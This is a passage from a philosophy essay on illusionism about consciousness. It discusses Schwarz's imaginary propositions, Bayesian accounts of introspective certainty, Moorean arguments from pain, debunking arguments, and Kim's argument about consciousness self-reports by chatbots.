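After this step her confidence in E is 1, because the probability of E given E is 1. The rule therefore works only if E is something she can be certain of, and "it is raining" is not.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey tried to explain learning from experience without assuming certainty. In his account, someone who glimpses a tablecloth in bad light may simply become 60 per cent confident that it is green and 40 per cent that it is blue, and then adjust her other beliefs to match. But Jeffrey never explained where the 60 per cent comes from. The glimpse alone cannot determine it, because someone who knows that every other cloth in the house is blue should react differently. Adding her earlier opinion about the colour is not enough either. If she looks again from the same place, the second glimpse should barely change her confidence, but an equally unclear glimpse from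 another angle should change it more. She is 60 per cent confident that the cloth is green before either second look, so her earlier opinion cannot explain the difference. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap raised this difficulty, now called the input problem, in his correspondence with Jeffrey in 1957. Schwarz thinks that nobody has found a plausible solution for beliefs that concern only the outside world.

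Schwarz therefore gives the perceiver something else to have opinions about. He imagines a robot that searches for mushrooms. A red cube under white light and a white cube under red light can produce the same signal in its camera, so the robot needs an opinion about how likely each signal is in each situation, and for that its database must contain something that corresponds to each signal. A bare tag such as "A" or "B" is enough, provided that each kind of signal switches on its own tag. The tag need not describe electrical events in the camera, about which the robot may have no information. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching tag and uses it to work out how confident to be about everything else. Schwarz calls the tags imaginary propositions and ordinary claims about the world real propositions, by analogy with imaginary and real numbers.

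Suppose the robot looks at a ball. Beforehand, it is 50 per cent confident that the ball is red. It expects tag A with probability 0.9 if the ball is red and with probability 0.2 if it is not, since a white ball in red light could also switch on A. The signal arrives and A gets probability 1. The robot's confidence that the ball is red becomes

P(red | A) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

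The robot is certain of A but only fairly confident about the ball. If it had known that only one ball in ten was red, the same signal would have raised its probability that the ball was red from 0.1 to about 0.33.

Suppose the robot looks again from the same spot and gets another A. If it counted the second A as fresh evidence, its confidence would rise to about 0.95. But it has a record of the first A and expects the same tag again whatever the colour of the ball, so its confidence stays near 0.82. A sensible person treats the tablecloth the same way. The robot can do this only because its database contains tags as well as claims about balls. It also matters that the robot is certain of A. If the signal gave A a probability of only 0.97, someone would have to explain that number, and the input problem would return.

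### From tags to felt qualities

Schwarz suggests that human brains work roughly like this robot, and that the tags may be what people think of as the felt qualities of their experiences. The robot does not need to store its tags separately from its claims about the world, so reality would seem to it to have an extra dimension. Its senses would seem to give it direct and certain information about that dimension, but only probable information about everything else.

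Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, explains the idea again without the probability theory. Suppose one of the signals involves the release of glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to communicate. The system could receive the signal and become certain of the tag while remaining unsure whether there was any glutamate. It also could not work out which tag was on from a complete physical description of the world. If it had a language and began to theorise about itself, it would be tempted to conclude that physics leaves out a special kind of fact. Mary, the colour scientist, would be in this position. She could know which brain state red things cause without knowing which tag goes with it. If someone showed her an unlabelled red chip, she would become certain of a tag but could not tell which brain state she was in.

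The account fits one familiar kind of certainty very well. Schwarz asks readers to imagine an ordinary skiing trip, with icy wind in their faces and snow passing under their skis, and to judge how likely it is that this is happening to them now. A reader may admit that she could be dreaming, but she can rule out the skiing trip completely. This is awkward for physicalists, because if experiences are brain states, she seems to have ruled out being in one brain state merely by being in another. As the philosopher David Lewis put it, "Making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy!" Schwarz answers that she does not need neurophysiology. The imagined trip includes tags that are incompatible with the ones her senses have just switched on, so she gives it a probability of zero.

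The tags also explain why it is so strange to imagine that skiing feels the way reading philosophy actually feels, and vice versa. Physics does not seem to rule this out, yet few people take it seriously. Schwarz points out that a perceiver could learn nothing from its senses if it thought that any tag might go with any situation, so it has to start out treating most pairings as extremely unlikely.

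Bensinger's gamma ray does not undermine this kind of certainty. If a gamma ray struck the camera and switched on A when there was no ball, the robot would be certain of A and wrong about the ball, but it would not be wrong about A, because A is not a claim about the ball, the camera or the gamma ray. In Schwarz's view, imaginary propositions can never turn out to be false because they do not distinguish between ways the world could be. The robot's certainty about A is therefore not knowledge of a fact.

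This raises the question of whether people are telling the truth when they say they are in pain. Schwarz imagines Bob, a purely physical being whose community has a sentence for the tag that burning one's fingers activates. Bob burns his fingers and says the sentence. Schwarz is inclined to call it true, because Bob has followed the rules of his language. He thinks that in a stricter sense it is neither true nor false, because it does not represent the physical world as being any particular way. He concludes that people do feel pain, and that only the special non-physical properties of pain are an illusion.

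Schwarz's account may not satisfy someone with a headache. She thinks she is certain of something that might have been otherwise, namely that she feels pain and not a tickle. Schwarz can say that the two cases really differ, because different signals reach her brain in each. But she may know nothing about those signals, so the difference between them cannot be what she takes herself to be certain of.

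No brain could follow the model exactly. An eye with 1,000 × 1,000 receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, would have 10 to the power of 1,000,000 possible signals. Schwarz expects brains to compress the signals into edges, shapes and colours before attaching any tags, and to rely on quick guesses when a rock is flying towards someone's head. People also forget what they felt last week, whereas the robot, once certain of A, stays certain that A occurred one moment ago, then two moments ago, and so on. Engineers process sensor readings in a similar way to the model, and neuroscientists have found similar models of perception useful. This makes it plausible that brains use something like tags, but nobody has shown that the tags make people feel certain.

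### A confidence of 0.9999

In *Bayesing qualia* (2019), Clark, Friston and Wilkinson accept much of Schwarz's account, but not its claim of full certainty. They describe the brain as making a hierarchy of guesses about what is causing its signals. Guesses at the top may concern tomatoes and tables, while those at the bottom concern small details of the input. The brain represents some guesses in the middle as especially certain, although they do not settle how things are in the outside world. Creatures that can reflect on these middle guesses come to regard them as special and irreducible, and are puzzled by them. On this view, the brain infers felt qualities rather than starting with them as data.

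As Kammerer reports their view, the brain holds these guesses with very high but not complete certainty. They say that reaching 100 per cent "locks solutions into place" and stops the levels of the hierarchy from adjusting to one another any further. But the person reports complete certainty, and she can still reflect sceptically on it.

Evidence could change the mind of someone who gives a belief a probability of 0.9999, but not of someone who gives it a probability of 1. As in the calculation about missing counterexamples, new evidence divides the odds on a belief by how many times likelier that evidence is if the belief is false than if it is true.

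A woman who is 99.99 per cent confident that she is in pain gives odds of 9,999 to 1. Suppose a brain scan produces a result that she considers 10,000 times more likely if she is not in pain. Her odds fall to 9,999 to 10,000, and her confidence falls to just under 50 per cent. If she had started out 100 per cent confident, she would have given zero probability to being wrong, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. She would remain certain even if she considered the result a billion times more likely if she was not in pain.

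This difference puts Bensinger closer to Clark and colleagues. He does not mind if people give a very high probability to their experiences being real, as long as enough contrary evidence could change their minds.

### Doubters, hands and Martians

In *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, Kammerer calls both theories "designed certainty views" because they trace the certainty to how the brain is built. He counts this in their favour, since it would explain why the certainty survives argument. But he thinks neither degree of confidence fits the facts.

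If people had a confidence of 1 in their judgments about their own experience, they could not abandon those judgments by ordinary updating. Yet the student with the icicle takes back his judgment that he is in pain, and other people come to accept that the edges of their vision are less detailed than they had thought. Strong illusionists, including Kammerer himself, go further and deny that they have felt experiences at all. Near-certainty allows for these changes of mind, but it is not special to experience, since people are just as confident that they have two hands.

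Clark and colleagues seem to attribute near-certainty to the brain's processing and full certainty to the person. Kammerer objects that this leaves people no room for doubt, even though it is people, not parts of their visual systems, who become illusionists. He also considers a version in which a woman is 99.99 per cent confident that she is seeing red and completely certain that she is completely certain of it. She should then be ready to say, "I might not be having an experience of red, but I believe that I must be having one." This sounds as odd as "It is raining, but I don't believe it", and people do not say such things.

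His other objection applies even if people are fully certain. He thinks that experience puzzles people because it seems to be directly present to them and to reveal its whole nature, an impression he calls the sense of acquaintance. This is an opinion about the access to experience on which a judgment such as "I am in pain" rests, so it differs from certainty about the judgment itself. For example, people are certain that 1 + 1 = 2, but most do not feel that numbers are present to them the way a toothache is.

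A defender could say that arithmetic is different because people can establish it by reasoning alone, so Kammerer adds a case about the world. A woman wakes up so convinced that there is intelligent life on Mars that she would bet her life on it. She can only guess how she knows. Perhaps she had a revelation, or met Martians who erased her memory of it, or had a small stroke in the night. She is certain about the Martians but has no sense of being in touch with them.

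Some patients with delusions seem to be in a similar state. One patient with Capgras delusion, the belief that impostors have replaced one's relatives, admitted he would find the story very hard to believe if someone else told it. A woman with Cotard's syndrome believed she was dead but did not know how she had died, and suggested the flu. Neither patient claimed special access to these supposed facts. The evidence is weak, as Kammerer recognises. Such patients may not fully believe what they say, perhaps nobody asked them the right questions, and their illness may have broken a link between certainty and acquaintance that holds in other people.

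### Schwarz's reply

Schwarz answered on his blog in 2023 that he does not think illusionists are a counterexample, because they deny that people have states that fit a particular philosophical account, and his model does not make anyone certain of such an account. He treats most other mistakes as errors of classification. A man who glances at fourteen pens on his desk may think there are fifteen, and so misdescribe how the desk looks to him, but he can still rule out that he is skiing. Schwarz concedes that this kind of certainty has limits. People may not be able to rule out feeling very slightly warmer than they do. In split-brain patients, whose two brain halves can have separate experiences, one half may not know what the other is experiencing. He replies that real brains only approximate his model.

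Schwarz also agrees that certainty does not always bring a sense of acquaintance, and gives more weight to how the certainty arrives. A signal makes the brain certain, without any reasoning, of something it was uncertain about a moment earlier. A creature that thought of these episodes as experiences would naturally have the impression that each one directly revealed a fact to it. Kammerer replied in the comments that high confidence would produce the same impression if it arrived in the same way, so the explanation doesn't need certainty. Schwarz thinks certainty does contribute, because part of the sense of acquaintance is the impression that the experience is fully revealed. Someone who can rule out every experience that differs much from her own seems to know exactly which one she is having. Kammerer still wanted an explanation of how certainty would cause that impression.

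Schwarz's reply weakens the comparison with the Martians. The conviction about the Martians arrived overnight and stays the same whatever the believer looks at, whereas the tags change every time she turns her head. His answer about illusionists is less satisfying. If the tags come with no description, being certain of a tag is close to being certain of "this, whatever it is", and something else has to explain why people believe that they have felt qualities.

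### What introspection leaves out

Other philosophers explain the impression of direct access as a mistake. Armstrong compared it to a stage trick in which a woman wears a black cloth over her head in front of a black background. The spectators do not see her head and think they see that she has none. Armstrong thought people make the same mistake when introspection does not show them that their sensations are brain processes and they take it to show that sensations are not. In a 2017 book, Dennett suggests that people learn from introspection what state they are in but not how they found out, so they conclude that nothing came between the state and their knowledge of it. Pereboom points to the lack of any independent test. People can check their eyesight with a ruler or a camera, but they can check introspection only by introspecting. They therefore find it hard to imagine introspective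 mistakes and conclude that there cannot be any.

Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, develops this idea. A woman judges that a tomato is red, looks again, sees that it is orange, and takes back her judgment. She also judged that the tomato seemed red to her, and a second look cannot correct that judgment, because it only shows her how the tomato seems now. To check how it seemed the first time, she would have to inspect the process in her brain that classified her visual state, but introspection gives her only the result of that process. Shabasson suggests that people regard a kind of judgment as infallible unless they have a way to check it and are in the habit of doing so.

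People also cannot check that they are not brains in vats, yet they do not feel infallible about that. Shabasson answers that being a brain in a vat would be a huge error of perception, and people are used to checking what they perceive. He also suggests that evolution did not supply a way to check introspective judgments because they are probably reliable already, and because any checking system could itself go wrong and would need another system to check it.

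According to Shabasson, people unconsciously infer felt qualities from this feeling of infallibility.

1. The woman takes herself to know infallibly that she is having a red experience.
2. Anyone who makes a judgment assumes that something justifies it.
3. So she concludes that she has some property that justifies her judgment.

Someone who judges that her experience is red cannot identify the property that she thinks justifies her judgment with the activity of her neurons, because she cannot observe that activity through introspection. She must also think that a different property justifies her judgments about green, since otherwise she could just as well have called this experience green. Shabasson argues that she could tell two such simple properties apart only by grasping and comparing them, so she believes that she has grasped both. Because she is not aware of having inferred any of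 this, it seems to her that she is directly acquainted with redness.

The step from telling the properties apart to grasping them is the least convincing. Someone who hears two different tones from a sealed machine may conclude that a different part makes each tone, without supposing that she has grasped what either part is like. Shabasson restricts his principle to properties without parts, but it is not clear why that should matter.

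Kammerer's objection to this whole approach is that careful reasoning can usually correct a mistake in reasoning. Spectators who learn about the black cloth stop believing that the woman has no head, but people who accept illusionist arguments still have the impression that their experiences are directly present to them. This is a strong objection to the view that people reason their way to the impression. Shabasson answers that the feeling of infallibility comes from a part of the brain that reasoning cannot reach. A brain scan might shake the woman's belief that she is infallible, but it would not remove the feeling. The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz similarly attributed the Müller-Lyer illusion, which also persists after people learn the truth, to an unconscious inference. But with this answer Shabasson relies on a fixed feature of the brain, as the designed certainty views do,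 and his view is no longer very different from them.

### Kammerer's built-in theory of experience

Kammerer's theory is meant to explain why people find it so hard to imagine seeming to have an experience without having one. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, he suggests that humans are born with an automatic system for understanding minds, which includes assumptions about experience, and that they use it on themselves as well as on others.

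1. Things can appear to a person, either correctly or incorrectly.
2. They appear to her because something affects her inwardly, and this inner state is an experience.
3. What appears to her is whatever her inner state resembles more closely than any other inner state would.
4. People name an experience after what it makes appear.

If Julie has an experience of a red rose, then according to these assumptions she is in the inner state that most resembles the presence of a red rose. She could be in that state when there is no rose, so it is easy to imagine that the rose is an illusion. If it only appears to her that she has this experience, she must be in the inner state that most resembles the experience. But nothing resembles a thing as closely as the thing itself, so that state is the experience. Anyone who thinks with these assumptions will find it contradictory to suppose that the experience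 is an illusion. Conversely, if Julie has the experience, she is in the state that most resembles it, so it appears to her that she has it. The system therefore makes it seem impossible either to be wrong about having an experience or to overlook one.

Kammerer thinks that nothing in the brain fits these assumptions. He also thinks that people can define "appear" differently, as a temporary tendency, which reasoning cannot remove, to believe something. With that definition, an illusionist can say without contradiction that people do not have felt experiences but appear to have them.

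He presents this as an account of how the impression might arise, and offers comparisons but no experimental evidence for it. People have some false everyday ideas about physics, such as that vacuum cleaners work by a force called sucking, so it would not be surprising if their everyday ideas about the mind were false too. The idea that experiences resemble what they are experiences of also recurs in the history of philosophy, for instance in Aristotle and Epicurus.

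The theory depends heavily on the words "more closely than any other" in the third assumption. If an inner state only had to resemble something closely enough, Julie's state could be very like an experience of a red rose without being one, and the contradiction would disappear. Kammerer gives no independent reason to think that people assume the stricter version. The surveys in which many people accepted that someone could hallucinate a pain are also some evidence against a system that everyone shares, although those people may have been thinking of injuries rather than feelings.

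### A program that calls itself infallible

Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris built a small program that reaches some of the conclusions these theories try to explain, and described it in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (2017). The program handles simple information about colours and answers questions by logical deduction. It derives the conclusions that it cannot put some aspects of its colour data into words and that colours might look systematically different to another agent, with red and green swapped, for example. It also derives the conclusion that no agent could be mistaken about its own experiences.

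This is closer to a diagram of how a system with no infallible access could come to believe that it has some. It isn't the diagram that Bensinger asked for, because a gamma ray could corrupt the program's data as easily as any other data. But the programmers chose the program's assumptions, and with other assumptions it would have concluded that it could be wrong. Whether people's brains contain anything like those assumptions is a question for psychology. The program also stops reaching its conclusion as soon as someone edits the code, whereas people keep the impression of infallibility through years of argument against it.

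A phenomenal realist can accept that the program works as described and say that it judges without feeling anything. But a zombie would share her conviction, so her conviction alone cannot show that she is different from the program.

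## Whether it is simply obvious that we have experiences

A realist who hears that a zombie would share her conviction can reply that her evidence is the fact that her head hurts, not her conviction. Many philosophers think this is enough to reject illusionism, however good the arguments for it are, because no argument could be as obvious as the pain.

### Two hands and a headache

The English philosopher G. E. Moore supplied the model for this reply in his 1939 paper "Proof of an External World". He held up one hand and then the other, and concluded that two human hands existed at that moment. Because hands can exist when nobody perceives them, he took this to prove that there are things outside the mind. He thought a good proof needs premises that differ from the conclusion, that the prover knows to be true, and that entail the conclusion. Moore could not prove that he had hands, but he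 thought doubting it was as absurd as doubting that he was standing up and talking.

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, gives a similar argument against illusionism.

1. There are times when people feel pain.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

Chalmers thinks strong illusionism is coherent. People wrongly judge that their visual experience is detailed right out to the edges, and this false judgment need not be a further experience. Strong illusionists could likewise say that people wrongly judge that they have experiences at all, and that this judgment need not be an experience either. Chalmers still thinks the view is false, because people feel pain.

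Illusionists may object that they don't deny that people feel pain, only that pain has a special felt quality. Chalmers answers that in the ordinary sense of "feel", there is something it is like to feel pain "almost by definition". He would prefer illusionists to say openly that nobody feels pain, as Dennett did in a 1978 paper. If Chalmers were an illusionist, he would say that the brain registers a state of the body, evaluates it negatively and tends to change it, and that no feeling is involved. He argues that anyone who accepts that people feel pain still has to explain why the brain process comes with that feeling.

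The argument can do without certainty. Philip Goff, another realist, rests his version on high confidence. A person then only has to be surer that she feels pain than she is of the reasons for denying it. Loginov (2024), in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, mentions Goff in connection with the claim that the reality of pain is more compelling even than that of the external world. If illusionism rules out felt pain, a consistent person's confidence in the two must satisfy

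P(someone feels pain) + P(strong illusionism) ≤ 1.

Suppose a woman is 99 per cent confident that she feels pain, and then meets an argument that would otherwise make her 60 per cent confident of illusionism. She has to lower at least one of these numbers. On Goff's version, she should stay confident that she feels pain, because that belief has better support. The blogger jacktlab, who gave illusionism a probability of about 60 per cent, has to accept at most a 40 per cent probability that he has ever felt pain in Chalmers's sense.

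### Begging the question

Illusionists object that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Chalmers describes how the exchange usually goes. The realist says that people knew they felt pain before they had any philosophy of mind, so she is not assuming a philosophical conclusion. The illusionist agrees that it is obvious that people feel pain, but says that obvious claims can be false and that her theory predicts people will find this one obvious. The realist accepts the prediction but replies that what needs explaining is that people feel pain, not that they find it obvious. Chalmers thinks the illusionist's side is more interesting but the realist's is right.

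Loginov reports Daniel Stoljar's defence of the argument. Stoljar compares the realist with Moore, who knows that he has hands because he sees them and does not first have to refute the sceptic. Likewise, a person can know by introspection that she is in pain, without first assuming that illusionism is false.

Stoljar is right that a person can know something without being able to persuade an opponent. Suppose a neighbour tells a man that she saw him in Leeds on Tuesday, but he remembers spending the day at home. His memory may not convince her, yet he can still know where he was. Now suppose a doctor tells him that he has taken a drug that gives people false memories of days at home. He may well have been at home, but he cannot settle the question by consulting his memory. Illusionism is like the doctor's news, because it offers an explanation of why people would find it obvious that they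 feel pain even if they did not. The realist can reply that her pain, unlike a memory, is directly present to her. But then her argument relies on acquaintance, not only on what everyone finds obvious.

### Kammerer's reply

Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, turns this doubt into a systematic objection. He first asks what "pain" means in the argument. Illusionists accept that something happens in people who sincerely say they are in pain, that it makes them cry and scream, and that it is awful. They deny that it has the felt quality that introspection attributes to it. The argument therefore works only if it is obvious that pain has this quality, not just that it is awful and makes people cry.

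Kammerer then asks how obvious it must be that we have experiences for a realist to reject illusionism on that basis. He thinks common sense is enough to dismiss a sceptic, who only points to a possibility that nobody has ruled out, but not enough to dismiss a scientific theory. For example, two distant events seem either to happen at the same time or not, but relativity theory denies that there is an absolute fact about this. Kammerer thinks that illusionism, like relativity, has strong scientific and philosophical arguments in its favour. So the realist must claim that the existence of felt pain has what he calls "super-Moorean" certainty, which would let her reject illusionism however good the case for it is and without relying on any disputed philosophy.

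The illusionist can attack that claim too. A relation to pain that gave people such certainty would fit as badly into the rest of nature as the felt quality does, and people might believe that they have this relation when they do not. The realist can reply that her super-Moorean certainty is itself super-obvious, and the illusionist can repeat the attack one level up. Kammerer argues that the realist cannot give this reply indefinitely, because nobody has a pre-philosophical opinion about a tenth level of obviousness. At some level she will need a theory, such as a theory of acquaintance, and if that theory already implies that illusionism is false, she is begging the question.

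Schwitzgebel compares this with an argument of David Hume's in *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism* (2022). Hume argued that people should slightly doubt that 7 + 5 = 12, then doubt their estimate of that doubt, and so on until they have no confidence left. Schwitzgebel points out that endless doubts can add up to very little. If the first doubt takes away 5 percentage points and each later one half as much as the one before, the total is

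5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10,

so confidence never falls below 90 per cent. A later doubt might also be a doubt about an earlier doubt, and so restore some confidence. He thinks the argument from pain only needs the existence of experience to be obvious enough.

Kammerer answered in the comments that his doubts come from specific arguments, which support the same conclusion at every level, and not from general caution. Schwitzgebel was not convinced that arguments against felt qualities carry over to every higher level. He also suggested that finding something obvious may already include being disposed to find its obviousness obvious, just as a rock's mass disposes it to attract any number of other rocks.

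Schwitzgebel seems right about the higher levels. The man who spent Tuesday at home can know that he did without having any view about whether it is obvious that this is obvious. Kammerer's objection is strongest at the first step. If there is a good explanation of why people would be convinced that they feel pain even if they felt none, they cannot reject it just because they are convinced.

### Whether the reply also defeats Moore

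Kammerer's objection does not undermine Moore's proof as a reply to a sceptic who points only to a bare possibility. But some philosophers who denied matter had positive arguments. George Berkeley, for example, argued that things like tables exist only as ideas in minds. If common sense can overrule Berkeley, Kammerer must explain why it cannot overrule illusionists. His reason is that their case is partly scientific.

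Loginov doubts that this part of the case is strong enough. Einstein and Galileo also used thought experiments, but observers later confirmed predictions of their theories, and illusionism has achieved nothing comparable. He adds that many scientific theories of consciousness refer to felt qualities. He describes the evidence so far fairly, but that evidence could change if scientists worked out in detail how the brain produces people's beliefs about consciousness.

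Loginov has a different objection to the argument from pain. Moore's proof relies on the common-sense belief that objects exist when nobody perceives them. For example, when Loginov leaves a kettle on the stove and goes to another room, he believes that the kettle is still there. The argument from pain relies on the claim that there is always something it is like to be in pain, and Loginov denies that this is common sense in the way realists need. "What-it-is-likeness" is a technical term that even philosophy students take time to learn. Everyday descriptions don't settle the matter either, because an illusionist can accept a patient's statement that his pain feels like something pricking him from the inside.

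The first point has some force, because people knew about pain long before they had the technical term, and it is hard to say how much of the term's meaning they had in mind. The second proves too much, because someone who thinks that only her own mind exists can also reinterpret talk about the kettle as meaning only that she would see a kettle if she went back. Loginov answers that he believes more than this, namely that the kettle is there now. A realist can likewise answer that when she says her head hurts, she means more than that her brain is in a state with certain effects.

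### Denying what one cannot help knowing

Other realists think that illusionists do worse than reject something obvious. *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism* (Maung 2023) quotes Galen Strawson's view that the denial of conscious experience is the silliest claim ever made. Strawson holds this view partly because he thinks any illusion is already an experience. Martine Nida-Rümelin argued in 2016 that realists should not even grant that illusionism could be true. On this view, anyone who has a toothache thereby knows what it is to feel something, so an illusionist with a toothache denies what she cannot help knowing.

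People can sometimes talk themselves out of what they know, as when a nervous man who remembers locking the door argues himself into doubting it. So the sincerity of illusionists does not refute the charge that they deny something they know. But the charge will not persuade anyone who does not already accept it, because people can also be unable to give up a belief that is not knowledge. Frankish agrees that people have a "potent intuition" that felt qualities are real. He thinks that while the neuroscience of consciousness is still rudimentary, the rational policy is to distrust the intuition and see how far illusionist research can get.

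Maung tries to show what illusionists leave out by comparing blindsight with very blurred vision, an example he takes from the philosopher Charles Siewert. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, can judge correctly what is in front of them although they report seeing nothing. Someone with very blurred vision may be able to judge no more than they can, yet things look some way to her. Maung concludes that experience is more than judgment. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that seeming to see is only judging, but less of a problem for Frankish, who can say that blurred sight sets off many reactions that blindsight does not. For instance, patients with blindsight usually have to be prompted to guess, whereas the person with blurred vision reaches for her glasses.

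*Establishing Illusionism* raises the objection by asking how illusionists came to know what they deny. Illusionists reject felt qualities because such qualities would not fit into physics. But the paper argues that a person can learn what a felt quality is only by having one, so illusionists must have had what they say does not exist.

People can usually deny that something exists without having encountered it, as with ghosts. The paper argues that felt qualities are different because nobody can learn about them by description. Illusionists reject this because they think a brain can represent a quality that nothing has. They can also argue conditionally that if anything had the features realists describe, it would not fit into physics. To say this, they need only understand the description. The paper's argument therefore depends on the view that the concept of a felt quality must come from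 a felt quality, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

### A belief that experience does not explain

The argument from obviousness assumes that people are entitled to trust their belief that they feel pain. Chalmers states the debunking argument against this assumption in order to answer it.

1. There is a correct explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
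2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So people's beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Some philosophers argue in the same way about God and morality. If psychology and evolution can explain why people believe in God whether or not God exists, it would be luck if the belief were true. Maung gives the example of a thirsty man in a desert who believes, through wishful thinking, that there is water ahead. There is water ahead, but it has nothing to do with his belief, so he does not know that it is there.

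The debunking argument would remove the support that the argument from obviousness needs. But it does not show that our belief that we have experiences is false, as the man in the desert illustrates.

This argument is a particular problem for realists like Chalmers. He thinks a functional explanation can account for what people say about consciousness but not for consciousness itself. If so, consciousness seems to play no part in explaining why they say it. In *The Conscious Mind* he called this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. His zombie twin would write the same book, and would say "I am certain that I feel this" for the same physical reasons. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this makes Chalmers's position absurd. In a passage Chalmers quotes, he says that on this view the physical Chalmers writes papers about consciousness "for no valid reason", and the papers happen to be right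 "by a separate and additional miracle."

Chalmers replies that "independent" can mean several things. A physicist could explain why someone believes that there is a table in the room by mentioning only particles. This gives no reason to doubt that the table exists, because the particles make up the table and the table causes the belief. Likewise, an explanation that leaves out the word "pain" gives no reason to doubt the pain if pain is one of the processes it describes. The argument casts doubt on experience only if experience neither causes the belief nor forms part of what does.

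This reply works well for materialists who think that pain is a brain process, because if that process causes the belief, pain does. It works less well for someone who believes that zombies are possible, because the same physical causes could then have operated without any pain. Chalmers admits that it then looks like luck that people's impressions of consciousness are correct. His preferred answer is that consciousness carries out the relevant brain processes in our world, and so has effects. But if something else could have carried them out, it still seems lucky that consciousness does. He concludes that neither realists nor illusionists have a fully satisfactory answer yet.

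### Acquaintance in place of a cause

Maung accepts, for the sake of argument, that experience has no causal role in producing beliefs about it, but argues that such beliefs can still be justified. Like Gertler and Chalmers, he holds that a judgment about a present experience can contain that experience. A part does not cause the whole, but it helps to explain why the whole is as it is, so the experience explains why the judgment has its content. Maung concludes that the judgment is not true by coincidence, because it would not exist without the experience.

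If people do make judgments that contain experiences, this explains why those judgments are true. But it is then a coincidence that they make such judgments. The same physical process produces the same words and the same confidence in the woman with a headache and in her zombie twin. In her, it comes with a judgment that contains a pain, and in her twin with one that contains nothing. Maung's account does not explain this difference. Chalmers himself says that his appeals to acquaintance, and to beliefs that contain experiences, do not answer the argument from coincidence. That argument is about people's impressions, which a zombie would share.

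Maung's account is also as narrow in scope as Chalmers's direct beliefs, so even if the woman is acquainted with her pain, she could be wrong to claim that no functional explanation could cover it.

The account also gives other people no reason to believe her. If the pain has no effect on what she says, she would have said the same without it, so her words alone are no evidence that she feels anything. A friend who believes her has to rely on something else, such as the thought that similar brains probably have similar experiences.

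Maung goes further and says that his account makes illusionism incoherent, because the judgment that one has an experience already contains an experience. Illusionists, however, deny that any judgment contains an experience. His account can explain how a realist's belief might be justified if realism is true, but it gives illusionists no new reason to accept realism.

### Whether anyone could correctly deny being conscious

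If it is obvious to conscious beings that they are conscious, a sincere denial might seem impossible or worthless as evidence. In *The Epistemic Asymmetry of Consciousness Self-Reports*, Kim (2025) argues formally that it is worthless. He focuses mainly on chatbots, which usually deny being conscious, but intends the result to cover any system that can report on its own consciousness.

Kim calls a judgment valid if it is true and rests on direct access to the relevant information. He assumes two principles. A valid judgment about whether one is conscious requires direct first-person experiential access, and anything with such access is conscious. Let C(x) mean that x is conscious, and J(x) that x can validly judge whether it is conscious. Then

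J(x) → C(x).

No one's denial of her own consciousness can express a valid judgment. If it did, the denial would be true and she would not be conscious, yet she would have to be conscious to make a valid judgment about her own consciousness. An affirmation can express a valid judgment, but it can also come from imitation or training, so hearing one does not settle whether the speaker is conscious.

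The proof is correct, but it depends almost entirely on its first principle. A person in dreamless sleep cannot notice that she is not dreaming, but a recording of her brain might give her good evidence of it in the morning. Similarly, a machine might use a good theory of consciousness and a diagram of its own circuits to correctly infer that it is not conscious. Kim's definition excludes this inference because the inference does not rest on direct access.

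Kim also says that denials of consciousness are no evidence at all, which does not follow. An answering machine that plays "Nobody is at home" makes no judgment, but its message is some evidence that the house is empty if people tend to switch it on when they go out. A denial could likewise be evidence if systems without consciousness were more likely than conscious ones to produce it.

The result matters most for people who claim to find by introspection that they feel nothing, as some patients with Cotard's syndrome seem to. If Kim's principles are right, such a patient cannot be reporting a correct observation. Illusionists admit that introspection seems to reveal felt qualities, but they argue on other grounds that it is misleading. Because their denial does not rest on looking inward and finding no experience, they can agree that it is not a valid self-judgment in Kim's sense. The theorem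 also does not help realists show that anyone is conscious, because it would be just as true in a world of zombies, where nobody could make a valid judgment about their own consciousness.

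## Whether subjectivity can be explained by what it does

The word "subjectivity" covers at least three things, and a zombie would have two of them, although philosophers often say that a zombie lacks subjectivity.

- She has private access. Information about her head reaches her directly, while everyone else has to ask her or watch her.
- She has a perspective. She thinks of the headache as hers and as happening now, and not just as something that happens to a certain woman on a certain date.
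- Her headache has a felt quality. There is something it is like to have it.

The zombie twin of a woman with a headache would also find out about its head without asking anyone, and it would take the aspirin itself instead of handing it to a neighbour. It would lack only the felt quality of the pain. Private access and perspective have functional explanations that work fairly well, so the dispute is mainly about felt quality.

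### Private access

A phone shows its own battery level but not that of a stranger's phone. This isn't mysterious, because a circuit connects the phone's screen to its own battery. Nerves likewise connect the woman's head to her own brain and not to her doctor's. In his 2018 paper on the meta-problem, Chalmers expects any intelligent system to keep track of its own states. For example, a system that judges that it is in danger does better if it also represents that it has made this judgment.

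If our access to our own minds depends on how our brains are wired, it is private only while that wiring stays the same. Commenting on Harth's essay on the two camps, one reader argued that people have private access to their thoughts only because no machine can yet read them. Another imagined a doctor who connects the brain cells with which a patient detects headaches to someone else's headache. The patient would be sure that her own head hurt, although the headache was the other person's.

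A critic may reply that even a perfect mind-reading machine would not give the doctor the woman's headache. That is true, but the doctor cannot have her haircut or her sneeze either, so this limit is not special to experiences. If the critic means that the machine would not capture how the headache feels, the objection is about felt quality rather than about whose headache it is.

Private access does not explain why experience puzzles people. Chalmers points out that people also keep track of their own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, but this does not usually give them the impression that science has left something out.

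### "I" and "now"

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went round the counter, until he realised that he was the shopper. Sider, in *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, asks what changed in Perry's beliefs. Something must have changed, because he stopped following the trail, but he had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Even believing "John Perry is making a mess" would have helped him only if he also believed "I am John Perry".

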